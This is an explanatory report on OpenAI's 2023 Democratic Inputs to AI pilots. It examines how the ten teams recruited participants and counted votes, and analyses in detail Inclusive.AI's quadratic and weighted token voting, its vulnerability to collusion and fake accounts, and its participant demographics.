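# Recruiting participants and counting votes in OpenAI's 2023 public-input pilots

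## What OpenAI asked the ten teams to do

Democratic Inputs to AI was a grant programme that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, ran through its nonprofit in 2023. Ten teams received $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. These decisions include whether a chatbot may give medical or legal advice, how it should talk about politicians, and whom an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI wrote in its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), that no single person, company or country should dictate such decisions.

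Anyone who wants the public to answer instead has to choose who takes part and how to combine their opinions into one result. The ten teams made these choices very differently, and other choices could have produced a different result from the same public.

The programme grew out of conversations between OpenAI and Polis, a platform on which people write short statements and vote on one another's. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a meeting in San Francisco in early May 2023 between Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, and seven OpenAI staff. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted Megill's help. OpenAI put out its call for applications the same month. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Perrigo that "mass-scale direct democracy" had become possible because AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual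 preferences," but the pilots were much smaller in scale.

### The terms of the grant

OpenAI opened applications on 25 May 2023 and closed them on 24 June. It planned to notify the winners on 14 July and wanted a public report from each team by 20 October. In that time, every team had to build a prototype, run it with at least 500 participants and publish its code under an open-source licence. Teams could choose from eight policy questions about model behaviour or write their own, though OpenAI said it cared more about progress in the methods than about the answers. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its account of the results, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten teams, with members from 12 countries.

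Nothing the participants decided would bind OpenAI, "at least for now", and critics have objected to this lack of power. Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* describes democracy on these terms as "a thin patina of legitimacy". Moats and Ganguly (2024), who also contacted members of six teams for their review *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, cite the view of Marci Harris of the civic-technology organisation PopVox that an exercise with nothing at stake is "market research". A non-binding pilot can still show whether a method works, but it is a poor guide to who would take part, or try to cheat, once the result counted.

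OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate (hear reasons and perhaps change their minds) and then decide by a transparent method. It did not require the teams to use a particular kind of sample or decision method. In a footnote, it called the selection of participants "a critical design question" and suggested that a policy about a minority might need more members of that minority than their share of the population, while a policy about children might need teachers and psychologists. Another footnote listed possible ways to decide, including majority voting, elected representatives and a randomly chosen jury.

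In its review criteria, OpenAI asked for strategies to include people of diverse backgrounds and with different levels of familiarity with AI. It also wanted small groups to have a chance to influence matters of significant concern to them, and it asked for protection against trolls and fake accounts. It preferred processes that teams could run virtually, though it conceded that this might sacrifice some of the benefits of meeting in person.

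These goals conflict. A team that posts an open link online can reach anyone who finds it, including one person using many accounts. Teams can reduce that risk by recruiting through a company with registered, paid members, but then they reach only those members.

### Fourteen weeks to find 500 people

Teams had fourteen weeks between notification and the deadline, and had to spend much of that time writing software. Money was tight too. A team that spent its whole grant on participants could afford $200 each for 500 people, and travel, a venue and interpreters for a face-to-face meeting would quickly use that up.

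Working online solved most of this. At a Demo Day that OpenAI held for the teams in September, the Collective Dialogues team said its tools cut a process that might take six months in peacekeeping work to two weeks. According to the transcript, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team had begun with Americans because it wanted to "solve the easy parts first". Moats and Ganguly attribute the similarity of the ten designs to OpenAI's call, which set a minimum of 500 people and required "scalable" methods. They read almost all of the projects as variations on Polis. They add that OpenAI was hands-off once it had awarded the money, so any pressure on the teams came from the programme's terms and schedule. Some of it also came from the applicants, since Polis and Remesh, the company behind the Collective Dialogues software, were already operating online before the programme began.

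### Panels, quotas and lotteries

A team that needs to recruit several hundred strangers within weeks usually uses an online survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a company such as Prolific or CloudResearch to take part in studies for pay. The team posts its study, and members who see it and find the fee acceptable take part.

Quotas can make such a group look more like a country's population. If a study needs 500 Americans, half of them women, the company closes it to women once 250 have answered. It can also set quotas for age and political party. The resulting quota sample matches the population on the chosen traits but may differ from it in other ways, since even its 70-year-olds are people who answer online surveys for money.

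A probability sample starts from a list of the population instead of a pool of volunteers, and gives each member of the population a known, non-zero chance of an invitation. In a town with 10,000 adults, for example, a researcher might draw 500 names at random from the electoral register, which gives every adult on it a one-in-twenty chance. Because the chances are known, statisticians can work out how much the sample is likely to differ from the town by luck alone. People may still refuse, and if busy or suspicious people refuse more often, the sample will under-represent them. But the researcher knows how many people did not take part and can follow up with them.

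Citizens' assemblies use the same idea to pick people who will discuss issues as well as answer questions. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines sortition as the random selection of a group of citizens representative of the broader population, and DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends sortition and deliberation together as a basis for governing AI. Organisers commonly draw twice, first to choose whom to invite and then among those who accept, so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age and education. This requires a register, a mailing and weeks of waiting, which is feasible for a city, but there is no usable register of "all of humanity", the public that OpenAI said it wanted AI to benefit.

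Every online method is also affected by the digital divide, the gap between people who have internet access, devices, skills and tools that work in their language, and people who lack them. A woman with a good phone can still be excluded if the chatbot moderating the discussion cannot understand what she says. OpenAI reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across this divide, and that some found their online recruits more optimistic about AI. If two thirds of a country were online, and 60% of them wanted chatbots to give medical advice, compared with 30% of the people offline, true support would be 50%. A flawless online survey would report 60%, and surveying ten times as many people online would only make the wrong figure look more reliable. Quotas for age and sex would correct the error only to the extent that age and sex explain the difference between the two groups.

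### How the count can change the winner

Even with a perfect sample of participants, the voting rule can change the outcome while everyone's opinions stay the same. Suppose four people each have four voting tokens, units of voting power that they may spend or keep. One person strongly prefers option A and spends all four tokens on it. The other three mildly prefer option B and spend one token each. Under weighted voting, each token counts as one vote, so A wins by 4 to 3. Under quadratic voting, a voter's votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they spend on it. Four tokens then give two votes and one token gives one, so B wins by 3 to 2.

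Rules can also differ over whose agreement counts. For example, 100 voters might be split into two opposed camps, one of 70 and one of 30. The first proposal has 73 supporters, all 70 from the larger camp and three from the smaller. The second has 60, with 42 from the larger camp and 18 from the smaller. A plain count of supporters picks the first proposal. A rule that requires a majority in each camp rejects it and accepts the second, which has what several teams called bridging support. Both counts are correct, but they measure different kinds of support, so any interpretation of a team's result should take its choice of rule into account.

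### The ten teams

OpenAI (2023) lists the teams in its public code repository, with their members and aims.

- Case Law for AI Policy, at the University of Washington, asked experts to judge sample requests to a chatbot, so that their judgments could serve as precedents.
- Collective Dialogues, which ran on Remesh software, used AI to turn large online discussions into policies with support across political and demographic groups.
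- Deliberation at Scale, a mostly Dutch consortium later called Common Ground and then Dembrane, put small groups into video calls with an AI facilitator.
- Democratic Fine-Tuning, by the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview people about the values behind their opinions and arranged those values in a "moral graph".
- Aligned, by Energize AI, let participants write and rate guidelines for AI and scored them with a method modelled on Community Notes, Twitter's system for crowd-written corrections.
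- Generative Social Choice, at Harvard, condensed a mass of free-text opinions into a short list with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation.
- Inclusive.AI, led from the University of Illinois, tried out voting rules with people with disabilities in the United States and people in the Global South, the team's label for lower-income countries.
- Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, combined online focus groups under an AI moderator with in-person groups under a human one.
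- Ubuntu-AI, at the University of Michigan with partners in Africa, built a platform that pays African artists whose work helps to train an image generator.
- Recursive Public, by the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the London policy institute Chatham House, sorted participants' statements by theme and fed them into further rounds of discussion.

### Deliberation at Scale

The Dutch team expected people to decide differently when they talked to each other than when they voted alone. One member, Brett Hennig, co-founded the Sortition Foundation, so the team knew about selecting people by lottery. Its first version nevertheless used a quicker method, in which people signed in to a web app that matched them into groups. Moats and Ganguly report that the participants came from "a representative sample", without naming the population it represented, and were randomly assigned to groups of three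 or four. Each group chose its principles together. Team members admitted that the AI facilitator could be clunky, but participants mostly seemed to enjoy the process.

The third and last test drew 449 people. Innovation Origins' *What did OpenAI think of it?* quotes a team member, CeesJan Mol, who counted 6,835 opinions on 602 statements, most of which the participants had written themselves. He felt confident that people agreed on 226 of the statements. But the average statement received only about eleven opinions, so agreement here means that most of a small group liked a statement. This is decent evidence that strangers can find common ground on a video call, but weak evidence of how the other 438 participants would have judged the same statement. Some participants also left during the discussion, and if the discontented leave first, those who stay will agree more easily.

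### Case Law for AI Policy

The Washington team consulted experts first and left the public for later. It drew up 33 legal questions that a user might ask a chatbot, based on posts in the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and a team member's experience as a practising attorney. In one, a man asks whether he needs a lawyer because a guest in his apartment has hit him and refuses to leave. The team recruited 20 legal professionals, all but two of them working in the United States, through mailing lists and personal networks (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*). The professionals met in small groups on Zoom in August 2023, and each received a $100 gift card for about an hour. Paying 500 participants at that rate would have cost half the grant.

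Each expert saw 20 of the cases, chose two to four, and marked which of seven styles of response would be appropriate, such as a content warning, a refusal or a recommendation of what to do. The experts also wrote down what their choice depended on, such as the user's state of residence or the stakes of the case, and then discussed their reasons for half an hour. The researchers combined the opinions without a vote, by reading the transcripts and shared documents and grouping the considerations they found into 25 "dimensions". Feng, Chen and colleagues reported 28 on a poster for *Case Repositories*. The difference matters little, but it shows how much the aggregation depended on the researchers.

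The University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?* reports that the lawyers largely agreed that a chatbot may give general legal information, but that advice on a user's own case calls for professional judgment. Lawyers are paid to give that kind of advice, and *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some of the experts worried about AI automating skilled work. Lawyers are worth asking because they know what can go wrong, but people who cannot afford one might well draw the line between information and advice elsewhere.

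The design did include such people. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would rewrite each case along the experts' dimensions. For example, a question about a mobile game company that sells user data became three questions, in which the company's advertisers collected no data, collected data for themselves, or collected it and shared it with the company. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, would then rate each possible response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same thing. At Demo Day the team said it wanted these raters to be diverse in politics, religion, income and ethnicity. The University of Washington project page describes this stage as a pilot with results still to come, so the team's published findings on legal advice come from the 20 professionals. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026)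 describes using the case collection to guide a model's answers as the next step the researchers envision.

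## Inclusive.AI: how its quadratic and token voting worked

The Washington team held no vote, but the Inclusive.AI team, from Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford, tested different ways of voting. It asked groups of people the same question about AI-generated images under four sets of voting rules, then compared the outcomes and how democratic people found the process. The participants were people in Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and blind people in the United States.

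Inclusive.AI's rules and much of its software came from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens under rules written in blockchain software. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, which makes it hard for any one of them to alter an entry unnoticed. Voting power in a DAO is usually proportional to the number of tokens held, so a member with 1,000 tokens has a thousand times the voting power of a member with one. The team wanted to know whether these tools could also serve people who have little power over AI companies.

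### From an email address to a vote

Participants signed up with an email address, and a service called Web3Auth created a crypto wallet for each of them, according to *Inclusive.AI*, the report on the pilot by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues. A wallet holds the secret key its owner uses to sign messages, and its address identifies the owner on the blockchain without giving a name. Participants could therefore vote as DAO members do without learning how to set up a wallet.

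Participants next chatted with an AI about a picture that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The prompt doesn't specify either person's gender, so DALL·E has to fill it in and may do so by stereotype. The chatbot asked, "Would you want this to be presented in a different way?" Participants answered yes, no or maybe, and the chatbot asked follow-up questions to clarify what they meant. They then joined a forum with others in their experimental group. The team had prepared topics from a pilot with 56 people for anyone who could not think of one.

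The last step was a vote on a proposal titled "Update Current AI Model". Participants divided voting tokens among four options:

- use the current model as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track users' preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests.

The team drew these options from what participants had told the chatbot and one another. Participants could not propose their own options, because the trial followed a scenario in which AI developers write the proposals. The researchers therefore had some influence over the result, since they chose which of the many ideas in the transcripts became options and how to word them. Two of the four options, using extra information and tracking preferences, are similar because in both the model uses data about the user to adapt its pictures.

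The researchers created ("minted") voting tokens and credited them to the participants' wallets. The ballot ran on Snapshot, a voting platform popular with DAOs, where each of the four experimental groups had its own space with its own rules. The team later reused the system for a study of how AI should interpret political videos, described in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024). In that version, when a participant clicked "Cast Vote", Web3Auth signed a message to Snapshot, and voting stayed open for 48 hours.

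### What the blockchain added

The team hoped the blockchain would make people's opinions transparent and rule out interference, and it gave some protection. Only a voter's wallet could sign their vote, so an organiser could not have altered the vote afterwards without invalidating the signature. A voter whose vote disappeared from the published record could have shown the signed message as proof.

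Accounts differ on how much of the vote was stored on the blockchain. In their report on the pilot, Sharma and colleagues describe Snapshot as a tool for off-chain governance, which means that votes are signed messages kept outside the blockchain. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) write instead that the system records votes and proposals on-chain and keeps only the discussion off-chain. Off-chain votes are cheaper and faster, but voters depend on whoever stores the messages to keep them all.

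Ordinary software could have done nearly all of this. A database could have stored each voter's tokens, and a spreadsheet could have calculated the square roots. The team could have published an anonymised file of votes for anyone to recount, and digital signatures work without a blockchain. The blockchain also had no effect on the steps that a suspicious participant had most reason to worry about. The researchers chose who could join, decided how many tokens each person got and wrote the options, and OpenAI could ignore the result wherever the votes were stored. Snapshot's most practical benefit was probably that it already offered both voting methods the team wanted to compare.

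### Two ways to count a token

A voter who puts *t* tokens on an option gives it *t* votes under weighted voting and √*t* votes under quadratic voting. Adding up over all voters (Σ means "the sum of") gives the option's total:

- weighted total = Σ *t*
- quadratic total = Σ √*t*

Under quadratic voting, casting *v* votes for an option takes *v*² tokens, hence the name. A person with 100 tokens always casts 100 votes under weighted voting, but under quadratic voting the total rises as they spread their tokens across more options. Putting all 100 tokens on one option gives 10 votes, while putting 25 on each of four options gives five votes each, or 20 in total.

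The Inclusive.AI papers often call the weighted method "ranked voting", which is misleading because ranked-choice voting is a separate method on Snapshot. In ranked-choice voting, voters put the options in order, and the weakest option is eliminated each round. Inclusive.AI participants divided tokens among the options, for example 20, 20, 30 and 30, and the 2026 paper's description of the method matches Snapshot's weighted voting.

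Snapshot's count of quadratic votes has an extra step. According to the *Voting types* page of its user guide, the platform adds up the square roots of each voter's tokens for each option, squares the sums and converts the squares into percentages. In the guide's example, Alice puts 9 tokens on option A. Bob puts 4 on option B, and Maria and John put 1 each on B. Under weighted voting, A would win by 9 to 6, but the square roots add up to 3 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. Snapshot squares these sums to get 9 and 16, and reports 36% for A and 64% for B.

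Squaring cannot change the winner, but it widens the margin. For example, 3 votes against 4 is 43% to 57% before squaring and 36% to 64% after. Anyone who reads a Snapshot percentage as a share of the votes will therefore overestimate the winner's lead. The team's statistical tests avoid this by using the share of tokens each person put on each option, before any square root is taken.

### Four sets of rules and the reasons for them

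The experiment combined each of two voting methods with each of two ways of distributing tokens. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations without telling them which one. Adding other methods, such as letting people tick every option they approve of, would have required more groups and many more participants.

The team included weighted voting because DAOs commonly use it. It added quadratic voting because it thought weighted voting tends to disfavour strongly held minority views. The team tried giving everyone an equal share of tokens, but thought a majority might still drown out a minority. It therefore also tried a 20/80 distribution, often called a Pareto distribution, in which 20% of the voters hold 80% of the tokens.

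The team gives two reasons for the 20/80 arm. The first is realism, because the fifth of participants who got extra tokens stand for "early adopters", who often hold most of the power in a new organisation. The second is fairness, because if a feature matters far more to blind people than to everyone else, perhaps they should get more tokens when the public votes on it. The experiment could test how people react to unequal power, but it could not really test the fairness idea, because each of its two rounds recruited from only one group. The extra tokens went to some people in the Global South over others in one round, and to some blind Americans over others in the other.

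In a small example of how the two factors work together, 25 voters share 100 tokens and each backs a single option. With an equal distribution, each voter has 4 tokens. With a 20/80 distribution, five voters have 16 tokens each and the other twenty have 1 each. The table shows the share of all votes that those five control.

| Distribution of tokens | Weighted voting | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
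| Equal (4 tokens each) | 20% | 20% |
| 20/80 (five voters with 16, twenty with 1) | 80% | 50% |

With quadratic voting, the five cast 4 votes each and the twenty cast 1 each, so each group has 20 votes. Under weighted voting, the twenty would lose 80 to 20. Even with quadratic voting, though, the five have a large advantage when there are four options. If they agree on one option, the twenty must all back the same alternative just to tie. If the twenty split evenly among the other three options, none of those gets more than seven votes.

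### Does the square root help minorities?

In this example, quadratic voting helps twenty voters, who are four fifths of the electorate. The rule protects people with few tokens from people with many, and people with few tokens are usually the majority. If the organisers had given blind users extra tokens so that they could outvote an indifferent public, the square root would have removed much of that advantage. It makes little sense to use both extra tokens and quadratic voting to protect a minority, unless the organisers think they have handed out too many tokens.

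When everyone has equal tokens, quadratic voting can make a minority lose a vote it would have won under weighted voting, contrary to the claim that it helps minorities. Suppose ten participants have 100 tokens each. Four want users to control their pictures with flags, and put all their tokens on that option (A). The other six want the model to adapt to the user, and split their tokens evenly between using extra information (B) and tracking preferences (C). Under weighted voting, A gets 400 votes and B and C get 300 each, so A wins. Under quadratic voting, A gets four times √100, which is 40, and comes last, because B and C each get six times √50, or about 42.4.

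Compared with weighted voting, the square root weakens a minority that concentrates its tokens. One can defend the new result, since six of the ten preferred either kind of personalisation to flags and lost under weighted voting only because they had two similar options to choose from. But this argument defends the majority, and the outcome also depends on how the researchers worded the options. If they had merged B and C into one, the six would have won under either method.

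Quadratic voting can help a minority more than one person, one vote does, but only if the ballot has more than one question. Suppose the ten participants vote on two yes-or-no questions, and four of them care only about the first. They spend all 100 tokens voting "no" on it, which gives them 10 votes each and 40 in total. The other six mildly favour "yes" and spend 25 tokens each on the first question, saving the rest for the second. This gives them 5 votes each and 30 in total. The four win by 40 to 30, though they would have lost by 6 to 4 under one person, one vote. Under weighted voting they would win by more, at 400 to 150. Quadratic voting is a compromise between one person, one vote, which ignores how strongly people feel, and weighted voting, which gives that full weight.

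Inclusive.AI compared quadratic voting only with weighted voting, but in the 2026 paper Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people in their study significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment cannot support this claim, because none of the four groups voted by one person, one vote and every participant came from a population the team considered underserved. Sharma and colleagues also warn that quadratic voting may give small groups more weight than their numbers justify. Whether it does depends on which rule it replaces, how many questions are on the ballot and how people divide their tokens.

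### The theory behind the square

Economists have a precise argument for quadratic voting, but it concerns votes that people buy with money. In *Voting Squared* (2015), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl explain it to a general audience with the example of a town deciding whether to build a park. Ideally, the town would build it if the people who want it would gain more in total than the others would lose. A majority vote cannot show whether this is the case, because a resident who would love the park and one who would barely use it each have one vote.

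Selling votes for a dollar each does not work either, because the person with the strongest preference can decide the outcome alone. Suppose each extra vote raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, and one resident stands to gain $1,000 from the park. A vote is worth $10 to her, so she buys many. Thirty other residents stand to lose $50 each. A vote is worth only 50 cents to each of them, so they buy none. The park goes ahead even though the thirty would lose $1,500 in total, which is more than she would gain.

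Quadratic pricing prevents this by making each additional vote more expensive than the last. The first vote costs $1, the second another $3 and the third another $5. It is therefore worthwhile for almost everyone to buy a little influence, but for nobody to buy very much. Let *u* be what a voter would gain from winning and *p* the increase in the chance of winning from one more vote. A voter who buys *v* votes gains about *p* × *u* × *v* and pays *v*². The difference is largest when *v* = *pu*/2, so a person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes. If *p* is the same for everyone, the votes for the park minus the votes against it are proportional to the town's total gain minus its total loss, so the park wins exactly when the total gain is larger.

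Only the square has this property. If *v* votes cost *v*³, a person with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many votes, and the count would understate strong preferences.

Posner and Weyl illustrate this with thirty people. Ten would gain 1,600 each from a project, ten would lose 800 each and ten would lose 400 each. Under majority rule the project fails by 20 votes to 10, although its gains would total 16,000 and its losses 12,000. Under quadratic voting, with *p* at one in a hundred, members of the three groups buy 8, 4 and 2 votes each, respectively. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, the same ratio as gains to losses. The organisers then divide the money spent on votes equally. If a town of 1,000 people collects $10,000, everyone gets $10 back, so a resident who spent $9 on three votes gains $1 overall, even if their side lost.

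The weak point is the assumption that *p* is the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) models the vote as a game in which every voter buys the best number of votes given how the others behave. The model assumes that there are two alternatives and that each voter knows their own stake but only the general distribution of other people's. Under these conditions, *p* differs between voters. If the population leans towards "yes", a rare voter with an extreme stake in "no" may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. But Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance of such a voter turning up is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, and that the expected loss from wrong decisions approaches zero as the electorate grows.

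The proof therefore applies to large electorates. Posner and Weyl cite simulations in which groups of a few dozen almost always reach efficient results. Each Inclusive.AI ballot had 18 to 27 voters, at or below the bottom of that range.

### Free tokens and a single four-way choice

Inclusive.AI had good reason to give its tokens away. If votes cost money, a rich person can buy many of them on a whim, and which decision counts as efficient depends on who can pay. Posner and Weyl changed their own proposal along these lines. According to a paper abstract on Election Law Blog, their book *Radical Markets* gives every voter an equal number of credits instead of letting people buy votes.

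Credits can still express how strongly people feel if there are several things to spend them on. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* recommends a version in which voters spread "voice credits" over different questions on a ballot. A voter who spends heavily on schools has fewer credits left for roads, and so less influence there. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon applies the method to a list of competing civic-technology projects, according to Gitcoin's *quadratic voting*.

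Inclusive.AI asked one question, and its tokens had no other use. Voters could not save tokens for a later ballot, and Snapshot divides a voter's whole balance among the options the voter picks. If a blind woman who depends on image tools for her work and a man who tried one last week both put their 100 tokens on flags, each casts 10 votes, even though the decision matters much more to her. Posner and Weyl justified the square as a way to compare how much a decision matters to different people, but the votes cannot show this when tokens are free and there is only one question.

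More modestly, quadratic voting still gives people a reason to reveal how much they value each option relative to the others. Under weighted voting, every token adds the same number of votes, so a strategic voter should put all of them on the option where an extra vote would help most. Under quadratic voting, each extra token on an option adds less than the one before, so the voter does better by spreading them. A voter who would gain twice as much from an extra vote for flags as from an extra vote for tracking does best with 80 tokens on flags and 20 on tracking. Those tokens produce about 8.9 and 4.5 votes, a ratio of two to one.

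How a voter spends tokens may also depend on what they expect others to do. A yes-or-no vote has only one contest, but with four options, a voter who thinks flags cannot win may move tokens to whichever of the two front runners they prefer. The count will then show less support for flags than exists. Lalley and Weyl's theorem does not cover such a case. Most participants in the pilot told Sharma and colleagues that they expected their input to be used in designing the model, so they had some reason to vote tactically. But the method was new to them, and many were probably just stating their opinions. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how people would vote once they had practice and knew which options could win.

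### Vote trading and fake accounts

Since each additional vote costs more than the last, people can gain by pooling their budgets. The essay *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* gives the example of two friends with $100 each, one of whom cares only about cause A and the other only about cause B. Acting alone, each buys 10 votes for their own cause. If they agree to each spend $50 on A and $50 on B, both causes get twice √50, or about 14.1 votes, which is 41% more for the same money. Two Inclusive.AI voters with different favourites could have made the same deal. Both their options would have gained on the remaining two, though neither would have gained on the other.

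This trade achieves nothing under weighted voting, because 50 and 50 make 100. Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* therefore treats collusion as a bigger worry under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. It also warns that people may pay others to vote a certain way if votes are not anonymous. A secret ballot is the traditional answer, because a buyer cannot check how the seller voted. A public record of signed votes lets the buyer check, at least if the buyer knows which wallet is the seller's. But Gitcoin reports that in January 2024 a court found that anonymous quadratic voting conflicted with a state's open-meetings law.

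In their report on the Inclusive.AI pilot, Sharma and colleagues concede that a black market for votes is hard to suppress. They add that the organisers could prevent trading if language models simulated the voters. That would work, but the process would no longer consult the public, which was its purpose.

One person can do the same thing alone by using many accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Sixteen tokens give 4 votes in one wallet, but 16 votes if the owner splits them among sixteen wallets. Dividing a balance equally among *n* wallets multiplies its votes by √*n*. If the five large holders in the earlier example all do this, they have 80 votes against the other voters' 20, the same as under weighted voting, so quadratic voting no longer protects small holders.

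Splitting tokens across accounts gains extra votes only under quadratic voting. But under either method, if the organisers give every new account the same number of tokens, a person who signs up twice doubles their votes. Requiring an email address does little to prevent this. In the pilot, the safeguard was the screening survey the researchers used to admit people, which is manageable for fewer than 200 participants but much harder for a public vote that anyone can join.

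Snapshot tells its users that quadratic voting needs a mechanism to stop large holders from dividing their tokens among wallets. Tally, which makes voting tools for DAOs, has called the lack of a solution a major obstacle to the method's adoption. For future versions, the Inclusive.AI team suggests biometric or physical identity checks, perhaps with a reward or a reputation score for people who complete them. Such checks could stop most duplicate accounts, but they wouldn't prevent two real people from making a deal. They would also put off some of the people the project most wanted to hear from. The team observed that revealing one's politics can be risky in some of the countries where it recruited, and it is harder for voters to trust a system with their political opinions if they have to show it a passport instead of just a wallet address.

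### What DAOs can teach about quadratic voting

DAOs vote often and publish the results, so they are an obvious source of evidence, but much of what they call quadratic voting differs from the pilot's method. Gitcoin, whose grant programme uses a related formula to fund public goods, says that DAOs commonly get a similar effect by taking the square root of each member's holdings. This applies the square root once to a voter's whole balance, whereas the pilot applied it to the tokens on each option. The two methods give the same result when each voter puts all their tokens on one option, but they can pick different winners when voters spread their tokens, as the ten participants from the earlier example show.

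| Counting method | Flags (A) | Extra information (B) | Tracking (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Square root of each voter's whole balance | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Quadratic voting | 40 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

If everyone has the same number of tokens, taking the square root of each voter's whole balance does not change the order of the options. It only reduces the power of large holders. Gitcoin says it has this effect, which follows from the arithmetic as long as those holders keep their tokens in one wallet.

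*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025), published in *Management Science*, studies quadratic voting when voters differ in what they know, and how well a vote pools their knowledge. DAO members often share a goal, such as making the organisation's money last, but disagree about how to reach it. A rule that shrinks the influence of members with many tokens loses some useful knowledge if those members have studied a proposal more carefully than others, but little if they are merely richer. Posner and Weyl's argument concerns people who want different things, and it does not settle which case applies to a DAO. The same doubt applies to Inclusive.AI's "early adopters", who might know more about image generators than other people or might only have arrived first.

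DAO votes also don't test the claim that quadratic voting measures how much people care. Members who vote on Snapshot can reuse the same tokens in the next vote, so supporting one proposal doesn't leave fewer tokens for another. The 2026 Inclusive.AI paper is closer to a controlled test because it randomly assigned participants to voting rules. But participants were given their tokens for a single ballot and hadn't bought or earned them. They could compare how fair the rules felt, but they had no holdings to protect and no reason to open a second wallet.

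## Inclusive.AI: who took part and what the votes showed

The Inclusive.AI team wanted to involve people who have little say over AI companies, but the people it recruited were mostly young, well educated and already using AI. According to OpenAI's transcript of Demo Day, team members said they had worked with disabled people, young people and people in the Global South, and wanted better ways to engage such groups in democratic decisions. The University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, lists teenagers, people with disabilities, people of color and people from the Global South as target populations. But the trial took only adults, and visual impairment was the only disability that qualified.

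### Recruiting through contacts and Facebook

Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that they recruited participants by asking people they knew, who could pass the invitation on (snowball sampling), posting on their Facebook page and sending direct messages. They ran a screening survey to select adults who used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT or DALL·E and either came from the Global South or had a visual impairment. Each participant received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour.

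The ethics section also says that participants could ask questions through their Prolific accounts, although the authors do not list Prolific as a recruitment route. Some participants may have come from Prolific, or the authors may have reused a sentence from another study.

Personal contacts were a sensible way to find these groups quickly. In a later funding application, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI*, the team wrote that several years of research in the Global South had built trust there. Trust matters when an invitation asks people to discuss AI with strangers and vote through a crypto wallet, which could easily look like a scam. But the friends of academics, and their friends, are more likely than their neighbours to have a degree and work with computers. They may also rate a friend's project kindly. Because the number of people who saw the invitation is unknown, nobody can calculate a response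 rate or a margin of error.

The flat fee probably affected the two rounds differently. Forty dollars is good pay for an hour in the United States, but it is several days' wages for many workers in Bangladesh, so people there had a stronger reason to join even if they had no interest in AI images.

### What the entry rule did to the sample

About 77% of the participants were under 35, 60% were men and 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. About 52% used AI assistants almost every day, and another 28% used them once or twice a week. By ethnicity, 40% were Asian or Asian American, 30% Black or African American and 21% white.

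Sharma and colleagues report these figures for the two rounds combined, but the totals still imply minimums for each round. The percentages match whole numbers of people if the sample had 184 members, 102 from the Global South and 82 who were blind. About 134 people had a degree, so even if all the blind participants did, at least 52 of the 102 Global South participants did too. That is a far higher share than among adults in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Of the whole sample, 142 were under 35, so at least 40 of the 82 blind participants were, although blindness is most common among older people.

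The Inclusive.AI paper says its groups reflected the demographic proportions of blind users and people from the Global South. Recruiting through contacts gives no reason to expect this, and the education figures make it very unlikely.

Requiring participants to already use generative AI was practical, because someone who has never typed a prompt would struggle to judge whether a model should add tags to requests or track preferences, and an hour leaves little time to teach them. But the rule excluded many of the people the project was about. A blind man who gave up on ChatGPT because his screen reader could not handle it would have been ineligible, as would a woman in rural Pakistan without a smartphone. The ballot concerned them as well, because people who never use an image generator still see its pictures in advertisements and schoolbooks, along with any stereotypes in them, such as nurses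 always being women and CEOs always being men.

The team did not apply the rule perfectly. Eight people said they had never used an AI assistant, and one did not know what an AI assistant was. Some of them may have used an image generator, which would have satisfied the rule.

The data on participants' politics are hard to interpret. About 45% identified with the Democratic Party, 12% with the Republicans and 2% with the Libertarians. That is about 108 people, but no more than 82 participants lived in the United States, so at least 26 people elsewhere must have picked an American party, perhaps as the nearest match to their views. Another 16% declined to answer, mostly people in the Global South, where answering can be risky.

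### 235, 183 or 177 participants

The team has published three different totals for the number of participants. The University of Illinois page mentions 235 users. In the 2023 report to OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues count 183 people, 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The 2026 paper gives a total of 177, and its results table lists 102 and 75.

The separate pilot with 56 people probably explains most of the gap between 235 and the other totals, 183 and 177, although adding 56 to them gives 239 and 233. In the abstract of a December 2023 talk, Sharma and colleagues described all 235 as people with disabilities or people from the Global South who had taken part in the randomized experiments. Neither paper fully supports that description.

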